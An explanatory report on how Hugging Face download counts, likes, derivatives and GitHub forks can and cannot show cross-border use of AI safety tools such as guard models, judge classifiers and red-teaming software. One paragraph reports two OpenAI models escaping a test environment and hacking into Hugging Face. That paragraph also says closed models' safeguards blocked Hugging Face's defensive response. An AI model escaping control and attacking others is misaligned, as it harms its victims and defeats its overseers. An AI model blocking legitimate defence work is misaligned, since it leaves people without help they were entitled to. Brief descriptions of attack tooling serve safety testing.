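# What Hugging Face downloads, model trees and GitHub forks show about the use of AI safety tools across borders

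## What would count as one country's developers using another's safety tools?

Safety artifacts are published models, datasets and programs meant to make AI systems safer or to test how safe they are. Companies, universities and government institutes, including American and Chinese ones, release them openly, and developers in other countries can download them, try them and build on them. Each tool's page on Hugging Face, the main site for open models, shows how many downloads it had in the past month, how many likes it has and how many models others have built from it. The page does not show which countries these users are in, so an official in Washington has no obvious way to tell from the counts whether Chinese developers use American safety tools, and a researcher in Beijing has the same problem in reverse.

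The answer would matter to people who propose shared safety tools as a confidence-building measure, a step that makes rival states less likely to misread each other. *Confidence-Building Measures for Artificial Intelligence* (2023), the proceedings of an expert workshop, proposes that AI companies share evaluations and datasets of refusals (requests that a model should turn down), partly because this could build trust between companies in different countries. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a research agenda, lists sharing safety and security research among the trust-based ways to slow a race between nations. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues, 2025) describes a precedent from the early 1960s, when the United States gave the Soviet Union basic designs for devices that prevent unauthorised nuclear detonation.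 Both sides gained from avoiding an accident, and the designs were simple enough to explain without revealing weapons secrets.

Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, argues that Americans would probably want even their adversaries to adopt a technique that makes a model 25 percent safer and 2 percent more capable. MacCarthy and Schonander (2026), in *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, want the two governments to hold regular technical talks in which each side shares the tools it has developed. Officials have taken small steps towards this. Before the Shenzhen summit of November 2026, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected an exchange of best practices for testing advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The AI agreement he described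 afterwards, in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), concerned human involvement in military decisions. Developers can download an open tool from the other country without any agreement between governments, and may have done so many times already, which is why download and fork counts attract attention.

### What the tools are and where people get them

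The most familiar safety artifact is the guard model, which classifies prompts or responses as safe or unsafe. Meta's Llama Guard is the usual example. *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026), a paper that introduces a safety test set in Albanian, describes the original Llama Guard as a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model fine-tuned on a list of risk categories to check both user prompts and chatbot responses. Developers can change the categories without retraining the model from scratch, which should help those working under another country's content rules.

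A judge classifier is a related tool that researchers use to score attacks on models. It takes a harmful request and a model's response and labels whether the attack worked, so researchers can evaluate thousands of attacks without reading every response. Researchers at several universities and the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, released one with HarmBench, a suite for comparing attacks.

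Sparse autoencoders are tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model. Each is a separate network that researchers train on the internal activity of one particular model to split that activity into features a person can label. Google DeepMind's Gemma Scope is a large collection of them for Google's Gemma models. Someone who works only with Qwen, Alibaba's family of models, has little direct use for it, so the use of this kind of tool in another country depends on whether developers there use the underlying model.

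Evaluation software, such as the UK AI Safety Institute's Inspect, runs tests on a model and records the results. Red-teaming software searches for ways to make a system misbehave. One example is Microsoft's PyRIT, which *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) describes as a comprehensive framework for probing generative AI. AI-Infra-Guard, made by Tencent's Zhuque Lab, is a rough Chinese counterpart. The lab reports in *Securing the AI Agent* (2026) that the tool combines more than 1,400 vulnerability rules with a harness offering at least 26 methods of attacking a model's safeguards. Datasets are the remaining kind of tool. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic released a widely used dataset of 38,961 attempts to attack language models.

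Most models and datasets are hosted on Hugging Face. Its *Models* documentation explains that each model is stored in a repository, in effect a folder of files with a recorded history. *State of Open Source on Hugging Face* (Hugging Face, 2026) reports that the site reached 13 million users in 2025 and held more than two million public models and half a million public datasets. ModelScope, which Alibaba runs, also hosts models and datasets and keeps its own download counts. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, hosts source code. PyPI, the Python Package Index, stores packaged programs that developers can install with one command.

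One tool can be on several of these sites. A developer can read Inspect's code on GitHub and install it from PyPI, and a guard model's weights can be on both Hugging Face and ModelScope. Each site keeps its own counts, and the public figures don't show when the same person has used more than one.

### Five degrees of uptake

The table separates five degrees of "using" a tool. Uptake in the strict sense begins when a developer tries the tool, but the most visible counters measure the weaker degrees listed above that in the table.

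| Degree | What the developer does | What can at best show it in public |
|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Comes across the tool and perhaps marks it for later | A like on Hugging Face, a star on GitHub |
| Fetching | Copies the files to a machine | A download or package install; an unchanged fork (a linked copy of a GitHub repository under another account) |
| Trying | Runs the tool on some examples or in an experiment | No counter; sometimes a paper or a bug report |
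| Adapting | Changes the tool for a purpose of their own | A derivative (a model made from another model's weights); a fork with new code in it |
| Running | Relies on the tool in training or in a deployed product | No counter; a paper, product documentation or a press report |

The right-hand column limits only what an observer can conclude, and the developer may have done more. For example, someone who gave Llama Guard a like may also run it in a bank's chatbot, but the like is not evidence of that.

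The most liked models on Hugging Face are not always the most downloaded. *Mirror, Mirror on the Wall* (2025) compared the most liked and most downloaded text-generation models on the site over 30 days and found that downloads favoured small models. *Learning From the Best* (2026), a study of 66,909 models on the site, analyses the two measures separately. Hugging Face treats likes as a sign of attention that does not always reflect usage.

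A download is firmer evidence, at least that files were transferred, but the public figure counts requests, not people, and can greatly overstate or understate use. In *The ATOM Report*, a survey of open language model adoption, Lambert and Brand (2026) warn that bots, automated tests and repeated fetching inflate the totals, and that a company which copies a model once to its own servers may count as a single download however large its deployment. A guard model that screens every message in a popular Chinese chatbot could therefore add only one download, while a student in Ohio could add hundreds by running a test script that fetches the model repeatedly.

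Forking a repository takes one click, so a fork suggests that someone adapted the tool only if they later changed the copy. A derivative model is usually stronger evidence, because it takes more effort to make and its maker chose to publish it. Some derivatives, though, are only quantized copies, which store the same weights at lower precision so that they run on cheaper hardware. A company that retrains a guard model for its own product has little reason to upload the result, so the most serious adaptations may be the hardest to see in public data.

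Outsiders depend on developers' own accounts to know whether they have run a tool. In July 2026 two OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked into Hugging Face. Hugging Face used GLM 5.2, an open model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, to detect and respond to the breach, as the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) reported. According to *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026), Hugging Face's chief executive, Clément Delangue, told the UN Security Council that his team used GLM 5.2 because safeguards on the closed American models it tried first had blocked the work. GLM 5.2 is a general-purpose model, not a safety artifact. Still, it is hard to think of a clearer case of developers relying on another country's model for defence, and nobody could have identified it from a download count.

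How useful the evidence is to a diplomat depends on its place in the table. Sheehan hopes each side can be confident that the other understands a risk and how to reduce it, which does not require trust in the other's intentions. An American official would learn very little about China's understanding from hearing that someone there had downloaded Llama Guard, but much more from hearing that a Chinese company had retrained it for new categories of harm or run it in front of a chatbot.

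A developer may also have good reasons to try a foreign tool without adopting it. Bucknall and colleagues warn that a rival could plant a backdoor in jointly developed safety infrastructure, and a cautious company might have the same worry about any foreign tool. It could study the tool, take the idea and write its own version. The tool would then have influenced practice abroad even though the company never adopted it.

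### Maker country and user country

An artifact's maker country is where the organisation that published it has its headquarters. Its user country is where the person or organisation using it is based. Use crosses a border when the two differ, as when a developer in Hangzhou uses Meta's guard model, Llama Guard, or a developer in California uses Alibaba's, Qwen3Guard.

| | Fetched from California | Fetched from Hangzhou |
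|---|---|---|
| **Llama Guard** (maker country: United States) | American tool, American user | American tool, Chinese user |
| **Qwen3Guard** (maker country: China) | Chinese tool, American user | Chinese tool, Chinese user |

The official in Washington wants the figure in the top right cell, Chinese developers' use of American tools. The download counter on Llama Guard's page combines downloads from the United States, China and the rest of the world. If it showed 1,000 downloads (an invented figure), anywhere from zero to 1,000 could have come from China.

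Download totals for each user country would still leave open which country's tools those users downloaded. Suppose Qwen3Guard had 600 downloads and Llama Guard had 1,000, and Hugging Face disclosed that 500 of the 1,600 came from China. Those 500 could all be downloads of Qwen3Guard, or all be downloads of Llama Guard. Only a count of each tool's downloads by user country would show how many were of each.

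The developer's country is easily confused with the user's, because most published statistics about countries in this field sort downloads by who made the model. Hugging Face reports that Chinese models accounted for 41 percent of downloads over a year. Kristy Loke and Stephen Casper repeat the figure in The Wire China's *The AI Issue America and China Can Cooperate On Now* (2026) and also note that China bans the site, which illustrates that the figure measures where the models came from, not where the downloaders were. *Exporting Ideologies via AI* (Ito and Takaguchi, 2025), which studies the influence of Chinese language models abroad, cites 300 million downloads of Qwen and more than 100,000 derivatives. Influence abroad depends on users outside China, but these totals do not separate them from users inside it.

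The maker's country is easier to establish than the user's, but it isn't always clear. Lambert and Brand assign models by the headquarters of the releasing organisation, which they call an imperfect proxy. They classify Hugging Face, which also publishes its own models, as European, while the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists calls it an American company. Many makers have no headquarters, and Hugging Face says about half of all downloads on its platform are of models from individual users or scattered groups without a clear geographic base.

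A user's country is harder to determine, because people and their employers can be in different countries. Microsoft Research Asia, which Bucknall and colleagues cite as the most prominent American venture of its kind in Chinese AI software, has worked in Beijing since 1998. If a researcher there runs Microsoft's PyRIT, an analyst could count it as Chinese use of an American tool, based on the researcher's location, or as an American company using its own software, based on Microsoft's headquarters. Either rule is defensible, but switching between them can change the amount of cross-border use an analyst reports even when developers' behavior stays the same.

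Students are also hard to assign to a country. If users are classified by location, a doctoral student from Hangzhou who downloads Qwen3Guard in a Californian laboratory counts as an American user of a Chinese tool. If she goes home to work for a Chinese company and keeps using Llama Guard, which she also learned in California, she counts as a Chinese user of an American tool, even though her nationality and habits haven't changed.

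Research papers are easier to assign to countries than downloads, because authors state where they work, which people downloading a tool don't do. Bucknall and colleagues could therefore credit a joint paper to each country involved, and found that China has been the largest foreign partner of American AI safety researchers since 2017. If a team split between Beijing and Berkeley tests a guard model, the tool has users in two countries, but the download count may rise by only one.

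## What does one Hugging Face download stand for?

Each download counted on a model's page is a request that a program sent to Hugging Face for one particular kind of file. The program may have then copied many gigabytes of weights, or it may only have checked that its existing copy was up to date. *Publisher Analytics*, Hugging Face's guide for organisations that publish models on the site, warns that Hugging Face does not deduplicate download figures by user.

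### Which requests count

A model repository can hold dozens of files. Developers split the weights of a large model across several of them, and some publish the same weights in more than one format. If Hugging Face counted every file, a person who fetched a model in thirty pieces would add thirty downloads. To avoid this, the site counts only requests for certain files, which it calls query files. The rule in Hugging Face's *Models Download Stats* works roughly like this:

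1. A program asks the server for a file in the repository.
2. The server checks which library the repository belongs to. A library here is the software that loads the model, and each one can have its own query files.
3. If the publisher has not specified a library, the server uses a default list. The main entry is config.json, a short file of settings. The others are config.yaml, hyperparams.yaml and meta.yaml.
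4. If the program asked for a query file, the count goes up by one. A request for any other file leaves the count as it was.

The default suits Transformers, Hugging Face's own library for loading language models. Programs that use it load a model with the from_pretrained command, which reads config.json for a description of how the network is built. A developer who fetches only config.json, perhaps to see how many layers a model has, adds as much to the count as one who downloads all the weights, while someone who fetches only the weights may add nothing.

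In their survey, Lambert and Brand define a download as any HTTP request to the place where Hugging Face hosts model files. Hugging Face's own, narrower rule still applied in June 2026, according to a forum user who summarised the documentation in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* (2026).

Hugging Face counts two kinds of request made over HTTP, the protocol that browsers and download programs use. A GET request retrieves a file, while a HEAD request retrieves only information about it, such as its size and a code that changes whenever the contents change. A program can compare that code with the one for its own copy and skip the transfer if they match. Hugging Face can therefore count a download when no file has been transferred.

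Hugging Face counts downloads differently for some kinds of model, including those in GGUF, a file format that people often use to run quantized models on their own computers. Each GGUF file contains everything needed to run the model, with no separate settings file to count, so Hugging Face counts requests for every GGUF file. If a volunteer publishes a guard model at eight levels of precision, one file for each, someone who clones the whole repository adds eight downloads. Hugging Face accepts this because most people fetch only one of the files.

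Diffusers, a library for image-generating models, has its own counting rule because people download those models in two ways. Programs that use the library request a file called model_index.json, while users of some graphical interfaces download a weight file by hand. Hugging Face counts both but ignores weight files in subfolders, because the library fetches those too and counting them would inflate the figure. Developers of other libraries can propose their own query files by editing a public list.

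### Loading a model that is already on disk

When a developer first loads a model, Hugging Face's Python library, huggingface_hub, saves the files in a cache, which is a folder on the developer's machine. According to a reply in the forum thread *Why is the monthly download count for my uploaded models still showing*, later loads from the cache don't add to the download count.

Under default settings, each reload of a cached model with from_pretrained should add one download, even though no weights are transferred. Hugging Face's *Environment variables*, the reference page for the library's settings, notes that the download function sends a request to check for a newer version even when the latest one is in the cache. The tests revised in Hugging Face's *Fix RequestCounter to make it more future-proof* load a tiny model twice and pass only if the second load sends exactly one HEAD request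 and no GET request. They require the same result for a model whose weights are split across several files. The HEAD request should count as a download because from_pretrained starts from config.json and Hugging Face counts HEAD requests.

Developers can turn off the check by setting the library to offline mode, which stops it from sending any requests. Hugging Face's *Source code for huggingface_hub.file_download* shows two other ways to avoid the check. A developer can tell the function to use only local files, or can request an exact version of the model by its commit hash, a long code that identifies one state of the repository. If the file for that version is already on disk, the function returns it immediately. Careful engineers often fix a model's version this way so that an update can't change their product without warning, and a guard model is an obvious candidate for this. The teams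 that rely most on a tool may therefore generate the fewest requests.

A first load may count as one download or two. The same source code shows that when config.json is not yet on disk, the library sends a HEAD request to learn the file's size and version, then a GET request to fetch it. If Hugging Face counts every request for a query file, as its documentation states, one load adds two downloads. The company may merge the pair before it publishes the figure, but its documentation does not mention doing so. In *Why do we call "download counts" a noisy variable?*, a post for the Hugging Face Data for Research group, yjernite lists the treatment of HEAD and GET requests and of cache hits among the choices that determine what counts as a download.

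Hugging Face's own services have also raised download counts by loading models. In the forum thread *How are downloads calculated for a model in the hub?*, the user jodiak reported that a private model had 11 downloads although its owner had only looked at its page. A reply confirmed that the site's hosted inference service, which lets visitors try a model in the browser, loaded models with from_pretrained and so increased the count. The person who replied offered to look into excluding those loads, but the thread does not record whether this happened.

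### Eight servers and one large company

Suppose a small American start-up runs Llama Guard on eight servers and restarts each one once a day, loading the model each time. A large Chinese company fetches Llama Guard once, copies the files to its internal storage and loads all its servers from there. It uses the model to screen millions of messages a day. Both companies are invented, but the request counts below follow from the library's code.

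| Set-up over 30 days | HEAD requests | GET requests | Downloads if every request counts | Downloads if a HEAD and the GET after it count once |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eight servers, daily reload, files stay on disk | 240 | 8 | 248 | 240 |
| Eight servers, daily reload, each restart wipes the disk | 240 | 240 | 480 | 240 |
| Eight servers, daily reload, files stay on disk, exact version fixed | 8 | 8 | 16 | 8 |
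| One fetch, then internal storage | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

In the first row, eight servers each load the model 30 times and send a HEAD request with each load, for a total of 240. Only the first load on each server needs a GET request, because after that the file is on disk. In the third row, the start-up's engineers have changed one line of code to pin the version, and the download count drops from about 240 to 8 or 16, though the servers do the same work.

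The Chinese company adds only one or two downloads, because screening a message sends nothing to Hugging Face. Lambert and Brand point out that cloud services also store weights. A provider could offer a guard model to hundreds of customers from one stored copy, and the download count would not include those customers.

The example also shows why location data alone would not show who uses a tool. If Hugging Face published the country behind each request, and the start-up and the Chinese company were Llama Guard's only users, about 99.6 percent of the downloads (240 of 241) would come from the United States, even though almost all the messages the model screened would be in China. To identify users from requests, an analyst would need to know how each user had set up its servers, which request records do not contain.

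### Tools that the count leaves out

The rule works best for models that developers load in the standard way, including the many guard models that are ordinary language models. Makers of less standard tools have repeatedly found that their download counts stayed at or near zero.

The best-known case on Hugging Face's forum came from Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. In *Need wget download count*, the maintainer of its new GGUF weights asked why the most popular GGUF release on the site at the time had no downloads. Users were fetching the files with wget, a general download program. The reply was that Hugging Face had not yet set up counting for GGUF models. Only requests for config.json counted then, and people who download a GGUF file directly don't need config.json, so the zero did not measure demand. Hugging Face has since added a rule for counting GGUF downloads.

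Makers of custom models still face the same difficulty. One developer reported in *HuggingFace model downloads are not counted* that neither direct Git downloads nor downloads through the Python library were counted. Downloads began to appear after the developer rewrote the software so that the model required a config.yaml file. In *Clarification on requirements for download count on model page*, another developer with a custom design concluded that the only way to get a count was to write a config.json and have users download it with the model. In both cases, the count depended on a packaging decision unrelated to demand for the tool.

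Sparse autoencoders are likely candidates for this kind of undercount. Researchers typically train one for each of many layers of a model, and may publish the whole set in one repository in their own format. Someone studying a single layer could fetch only the file for that layer. If the repository has no query file, or no user's program requests it, the count stays at zero however many laboratories use the set. If a program does request a config.json first, the count rises by the same amount whether the researcher downloads one autoencoder or four hundred.

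A safety classifier can have a similar problem if its makers built it outside the standard libraries, for example as a small network that takes another model's internal activity as input. Downloads may also go uncounted when makers keep several versions of a tool on separate branches of one repository. A user who did this reported in *How to correctly count downloads in revisions in the transformers hub* that requests for the settings files on those branches did not seem to count. This is one person's observation, and the written rule does not mention branches.

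Developers can also publish a guard model as an adapter, a small add-on file that changes how a base model behaves. Download counts for adapters can be inconsistent. In *Downloads not being tracked*, the maker of two image-model adapters reported that one had a download count and the other did not. The maker suspected that Hugging Face did not count people who downloaded only the weight file, but could not explain why this affected only one adapter.

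A model's download count can still be wrong when it has a config.json file. The publisher who started the thread about zero monthly downloads had uploaded two models in July, both with a config.json that the loading script fetched automatically. The count stayed at zero until the publisher wrote to Hugging Face's support team and removed the tag "colpali" from the models' descriptions. Nobody in the thread explained why the tag mattered, but a tag that assigns a model to a library with different query files would have this effect. In *Downloads counter for models in huggingface*, a developer whose config.json lacked the usual model-type entry tried three ways of downloading the model, but the count stayed at 11. Nobody in that thread found the cause.

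These are individual complaints, mostly from people who noticed a problem because they expected a higher number. They show that a count of zero can be wrong, but not how often. For a safety tool, it makes sense to check the repository's file list before interpreting a low count. If the repository has no config.json and no library with its own counting rule, the count is little evidence of how much the tool is used.

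The problem also affects comparisons between countries. If an American laboratory published mainly autoencoders in its own format and a Chinese company published guard models that load through Transformers, the Chinese tools would show far more downloads even if developers used both equally. Broad statistics about the site don't correct for this, since researchers often leave out small or obscure repositories. *Learning From the Best*, for example, started with about 2.67 million models and dropped, among others, repositories smaller than 300 MiB and those with fewer than two likes. These filters would exclude many compact classifiers and little-known interpretability models.

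### Datasets follow a different rule

Safety datasets, such as collections of harmful prompts, have no config.json that every user must load, so Hugging Face groups requests instead. According to its *Datasets Download Stats*, all the files that a user fetches from one dataset within five minutes count as a single download. Hugging Face tells users apart by IP address, the number that identifies an internet connection. As with models, both GET and HEAD requests count.

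This removes some of the repetition that inflates model counts. A researcher who fetches forty files of test prompts in three minutes adds one download. If the start-up's eight servers shared one IP address and all loaded a dataset within the same five minutes each day, they would add 30 downloads in 30 days, compared with about 240 for a model. With separate addresses, they would add 240.

IP addresses are a poor way to count people. Thirty students who download a dataset during the same class through one university connection may count as one user, while a single researcher who rents cloud machines may appear under a new address every day and count as many. A large dataset that takes an hour to download could also be counted more than once, because its files fall into different five-minute periods. The dataset figure is closer to a count of sessions than the model figure is, but it still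 does not count each user exactly once.

Until September 2024, Hugging Face measured dataset downloads differently, by counting calls to load_dataset, the loading command in its Python library for datasets. It excluded calls from its own automated tests on GitHub. The count missed downloads made through the website or with wget, but included calls to load_dataset that fetched the data from another site. Anthropic's collection of attacks on language models, released in 2022, has been on the site under both rules, so a jump or dip in its downloads around September 2024 could reflect the new rule rather than a change in the number of researchers using it.

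### Last month and all time

The download count on a model's page covers the last 30 days, so it can fall while use of the tool is steady or growing. The Chinese company in the example would add one or two downloads when it fetched Llama Guard. Those downloads would drop out of the count a month later, although the company would still be screening every message with the model. A tool that many companies adopted at release and still run can therefore show few downloads.

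The 30-day window may explain some of the swings in download counts that puzzle publishers. In the thread that jodiak started, another user described a model whose displayed count had fallen from about 300,000 to about 100,000, but nobody confirmed why. *Learning From the Best* found only a moderate rank correlation between likes and downloads (0.36, where 1 would mean the two rankings are identical). This could be partly because likes accumulate from the day a model appears, while the download count covers only 30 days.

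Hugging Face also keeps an all-time total. Its API omits this total by default, so researchers have to request it specifically, as a reply in *I tried querying downloads_all_time for some models using HF API Model Info* explains. The total does not show when the downloads happened. Organisations on Hugging Face's paid team and enterprise plans can export daily figures, but only for their own models and datasets. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) draws on the company's internal databases, which provided weekly figures for the full history. Other outsiders have to record the total at regular intervals and subtract each value from the next. Lambert and Brand have done this every day since July 2025, and they use these records for their monthly figures from August 2025 onwards.

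Subtracting an earlier all-time download total from a later one gives the downloads in between only if the total never falls. In June 2026, a developer tracking popular models found that the total had fallen for several of them. The figures in *downloadsAllTime decreasing day-over-day for multiple public models* cover five days.

| Model | All-time total, 8 June 2026 | All-time total, 13 June 2026 | Change |
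|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 19,704,972 | 18,001,904 | −8.6% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 11,183,510 | 10,782,371 | −3.6% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 6,692,783 | 5,999,035 | −10.4% |

People can't undo a download, so a falling total means that Hugging Face changed its records or made an error in adding them up. Users in the thread suggested several causes, including the removal of bot traffic, a change in the query files and a bug. A Hugging Face representative replied that the team knew about the issue and was working on it, but did not give the cause. All three models are Chinese, but the developer picked them as examples, so they don't show that the problem was confined to Chinese models or was worse for them.

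Another user in the thread recommended treating any fall as a revision of the counter and recording that day's downloads as unknown. This avoids negative downloads but doesn't correct the rest of the series. If 1.7 million downloads are removed from a model's total in June, some of the increases in earlier months were presumably wrong too, and an outsider can't tell which. Upward revisions are even harder to spot because they look like ordinary growth. Anyone arguing that downloads of a guard model rose after a summit or a new law would first have to rule out a change in the counting during the same weeks.

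## How much of the count comes from machines, and can it be filtered out?

Repeated requests, many of them from automated programs, probably make up most of Hugging Face's raw download count, although nobody has published an exact share. Two research teams have tried to clean the figures. *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses internal records that count each user at most once per model per day. Lambert and Brand removed unusual spikes from part of their data and compared each model with others of its size. Both approaches are useful for following broad trends among popular models but less suited to safety artifacts.

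### Where the automated requests come from

Many software projects run automated tests whenever someone changes the code, a practice called continuous integration (CI). A project that works with language models needs a model to test with, and developers usually pick a small one because it loads quickly. If the test machines start with empty disks, they download the model again on every run.

*Economies of Open Intelligence* gives the example of vLLM, a popular program for running language models on servers. Its tests automatically download OPT-125M, a small model Meta released in 2022 that few people still use. Luu (2026), in *Keeping vLLM Production Quality*, reports that vLLM's developers merged 1,918 changes in June 2026, about 64 a day. If each change triggered ten test jobs (an invented figure) and each job downloaded OPT-125M once, the tests would add 19,180 downloads in a month.

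Some models exist only for testing. Hugging Face's *tiny-random-OPTForCausalLM* belongs to the company's internal testing account and has no description and no likes, but its page showed 316,506 downloads in a month. The name suggests a small network with random weights, which developers can use to check that a program runs but which can't write a sensible sentence. The same monthly count for a guard model would look like wide use.

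Test traffic can also stop abruptly. Some tests for DeepSpeed, a library for training large models, failed because Hugging Face was rejecting requests over a rate limit. DeepSpeed's *Avoid HF Hub access in CPU unit test setup* stopped the setup of those tests from contacting the site. A change like this can lower a test model's download count even if no user has stopped using the model.

A project that tested its software with Llama Guard every 30 minutes would send 48 requests a day, or 1,440 in 30 days. If Hugging Face counted each user at most once a day for each model, those tests would add 30 downloads. The table compares this project with other hypothetical users, assuming that loading a model sends one counted request and that all of an organisation's machines count as one user.

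| User over 30 days | Raw downloads | Downloads with each user counted once a day |
|---|---|---|
| Test job that runs every 30 minutes | 1,440 | 30 |
| Eight servers that each restart once a day | 240 | 30 |
| Script that sends one request a second | 2,592,000 | 30 |
| Student who tries the model once | 1 | 1 |
| Company that copies the model once and runs it on its own servers | 1 | 1 |

Daily counting removes about 98 percent of the test job's downloads, but the job still counts 30 times as much as the company that runs the model in its product.

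The script in the third row shows how easily a publisher could inflate a model's raw count on purpose. Doing so wouldn't require transferring the weights, since Hugging Face also counts requests that only check a file's details. Daily counting would defeat a simple script, but someone who controlled 1,000 accounts or internet addresses might still add 30,000 downloads a month. Lambert and Brand attribute an outlier in their derivative counts for June 2024 mostly to spam, which is some evidence that people flood the site. But that spam consisted of uploaded models, so it doesn't show that anyone has inflated downloads.

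### Requests from coding agents

Coding agents, AI programs that write and run code for a person, are a newer source of requests. Hugging Face publishes a dataset showing each agent's share of the requests it can attribute to agents. Its Python library detects when it is running inside a known agent and adds the agent's name to each request. The dataset excludes requests that agents send without this library.

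| Agent | April 2026 | May 2026 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code (Anthropic) | 67.8% | 6.4% | 23.9% |
| Codex (OpenAI) | 10.4% | 14.1% | 19.8% |
| Agents without a registered name | 4.5% | 59.8% | 37.7% |

Claude Code's share rose again to 44.4 percent in July, according to The AI Wire's *Hugging Face Hub analysis* (2026), a summary of Hugging Face's mid-year report. Hugging Face advises against comparisons with April, when it was still introducing the labels. The later swings may also partly reflect which agents had registered their names.

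The dataset gives shares rather than totals and does not break requests down by model, so nobody can use it to subtract agent downloads from Llama Guard's count. Hugging Face mentions tens of millions of agent requests in all, including searches and uploads. Friedman examined the 3,000 most downloaded models on 9 July 2026 in *Reading Hugging Face's Download Distribution as a Signal About Compute Markets*. The leading model had 255.4 million downloads, or 9.1 percent of the sample's total, which implies a total of about 2.8 billion, apparently over the usual 30 days. Even if every labelled agent request had been a download, agents would have added at most a few percent to that total.

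Some agents send many more requests per user than others. In May 2026, Cursor's command-line agent accounted for 15.4 percent of labelled requests but 7.0 percent of users. Google's Antigravity accounted for 1.7 percent of requests and 6.8 percent of users.

Unlike most test jobs, an agent is often doing something a person has just asked for. A developer in Shanghai might ask an agent to find a suitable guard model, and it might download and test five but keep only one. All five would gain a download, even though the developer might never learn which other four the agent tried. Daily counting would not remove the extra downloads, because they are of different models.

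### Counting each user once a day

*Economies of Open Intelligence* has nine authors, four of whom work at Hugging Face, and the team had access to the company's internal records. These run from June 2020, when Hugging Face began recording downloads, to August 2025. According to the paper's later revision, downloads are counted at most once per user per model per day. The team removed models with fewer than 200 total downloads because their traffic might come mainly from automatic processes or from the models' own developers.

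The floor of 200 downloads left 851,000 of the 1.88 million models on the site, with 2.2 billion downloads between them. It removed more than half of the models but only 2.4 percent of the downloads, so it makes little difference to a study of the whole site. It matters more for specialised safety tools. If 150 researchers each downloaded a sparse autoencoder once, it would fall below the floor, even though 150 users would be a large audience for that kind of tool.

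The raw figures are far larger. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* (2025) added up the downloads of the site's 50 leading publishers on 1 October 2025.

| | Raw count, 50 publishers | Raw count, whole site | Deduplicated count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Models covered | 72,423 | 2,126,833 | About 851,000 |
| Data up to | 1 October 2025 | 1 October 2025 | August 2025 |
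| Downloads | 36.5 billion | 45.4 billion | 2.2 billion |

The 50 publishers' raw downloads are about 17 times the deduplicated count, even though that count covers nearly 12 times as many models. The raw count for the whole site, which is about 20 times the deduplicated count, is a fairer comparison because the 851,000 models in the deduplicated count account for nearly all downloads. If repeated requests explained the entire difference, about 95 percent of raw downloads would come from users requesting the same model again on the same day.

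That is only a rough estimate. The raw data cover a slightly longer period, and the deduplicated data leave out models that their owners had deleted or made private before the team collected its records. *Economies of Open Intelligence* also gives a second figure, 1.7 billion, for all unique downloads on the site, without reconciling it with the 2.2 billion. Deduplication is also an imperfect filter for machine traffic, because it removes the repeat requests of a student who restarts a notebook ten times in an afternoon but keeps every request from a test job that runs once a day.

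The count also depends heavily on how Hugging Face identifies a user, which the paper's methods section does not define. If it identifies users by account, all the test jobs that sign in with one company's account count as one user. If it uses IP addresses, as it does for datasets, a test service that rents a new machine for every run could appear as 48 users a day, and the job in the earlier example would keep all 1,440 downloads.

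Readers can easily mistake raw download counts for deduplicated ones, because the paper's public dashboard uses the less precise public data. Praas, Balland and Ríos (2025) used the dashboard to report more than 750 million downloads in 2025 for small and medium-sized Qwen2.5 models, about a third of the paper's deduplicated total for all models combined over five years.

The dashboard's results can differ greatly from the paper's, though the paper describes the difference as slight. The Decoder's *China wins the open model race* gives Chinese developers 44.2 percent of downloads of popular new models, while the paper gives them 17.1 percent for models created in the year to August 2025. The periods differ, and other settings may too, but anyone quoting a figure from this project should check which data it came from.

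### Old models and the one-year limit

Downloads on Hugging Face are heavily concentrated. According to the mid-year report that The AI Wire summarises, 1.5 percent of model repositories received 99.2 percent of downloads. In Friedman's sample of the 3,000 leading models, the top ten received 24.8 percent and the top 100 received 53.4 percent.

Of the 25 most downloaded models in the mid-year report, 13 date from 2022 and none from 2026. One of the 25 is all-MiniLM-L6-v2, a small model that turns sentences into lists of numbers so that programs can search them by meaning. It had 1.55 billion downloads in seven months, or about 85 every second, but only 5,156 likes.

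*Economies of Open Intelligence* attributes many downloads of older models to outdated software that keeps loading them without meaningful use. theCUBE Research, a technology analysis firm, sees the same pattern as a sign that companies have built small, stable models into their products. Both explanations are plausible, and the raw count can't separate them because a forgotten test script and a busy search engine can send identical requests.

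To limit the effect of old software, *Economies of Open Intelligence* uses a Rolling Window Filter, which counts a download in the main analysis only if it happened within a year of the model's creation. The paper argues that better or more efficient versions usually appear well within a year, so later downloads are more likely to come from machines that nobody has updated.

That assumption is fair for chatbots but poor for judge classifiers. A laboratory that scores a new attack with a new judge can't fairly compare the result with scores from an older judge. Researchers therefore have a reason to keep the same judge for years, even when a better one exists.

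HarmBench's judge classifier came out in February 2024. The Rolling Window Filter would drop every download of it from February 2025 onwards, however many researchers still used it. If a similar judge had a steady 500 deduplicated downloads a month for 30 months, the filter would keep 6,000 of its 15,000 downloads and show none for the last 18 months, as if researchers had stopped using it after a year.

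Some widely downloaded safety classifiers for images raise the same problem. *Model statistics of the 50 most downloaded entities on Hugging Face* ranks a Falcons.ai model that flags sexual images as the seventh most downloaded model on the site. CompVis, a German research group, was among the 50 leading publishers because of its safety checker for images made with Stable Diffusion. Image software can load such a checker automatically, so the person generating the pictures may not know it is there. These automated requests may still mean that the checker is screening images as intended.

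*Economies of Open Intelligence*, which combines daily counting with the one-year limit, does not list the Falcons.ai model among the ten most downloaded models of all time. Some of the models it does list look like components that software fetches automatically. One repository is called "dependencies", another is called "misc", and a third is a mirror of an object-detection model. These names suggest, but don't prove, that the filters miss some automatic traffic while removing a classifier that many services may rely on.

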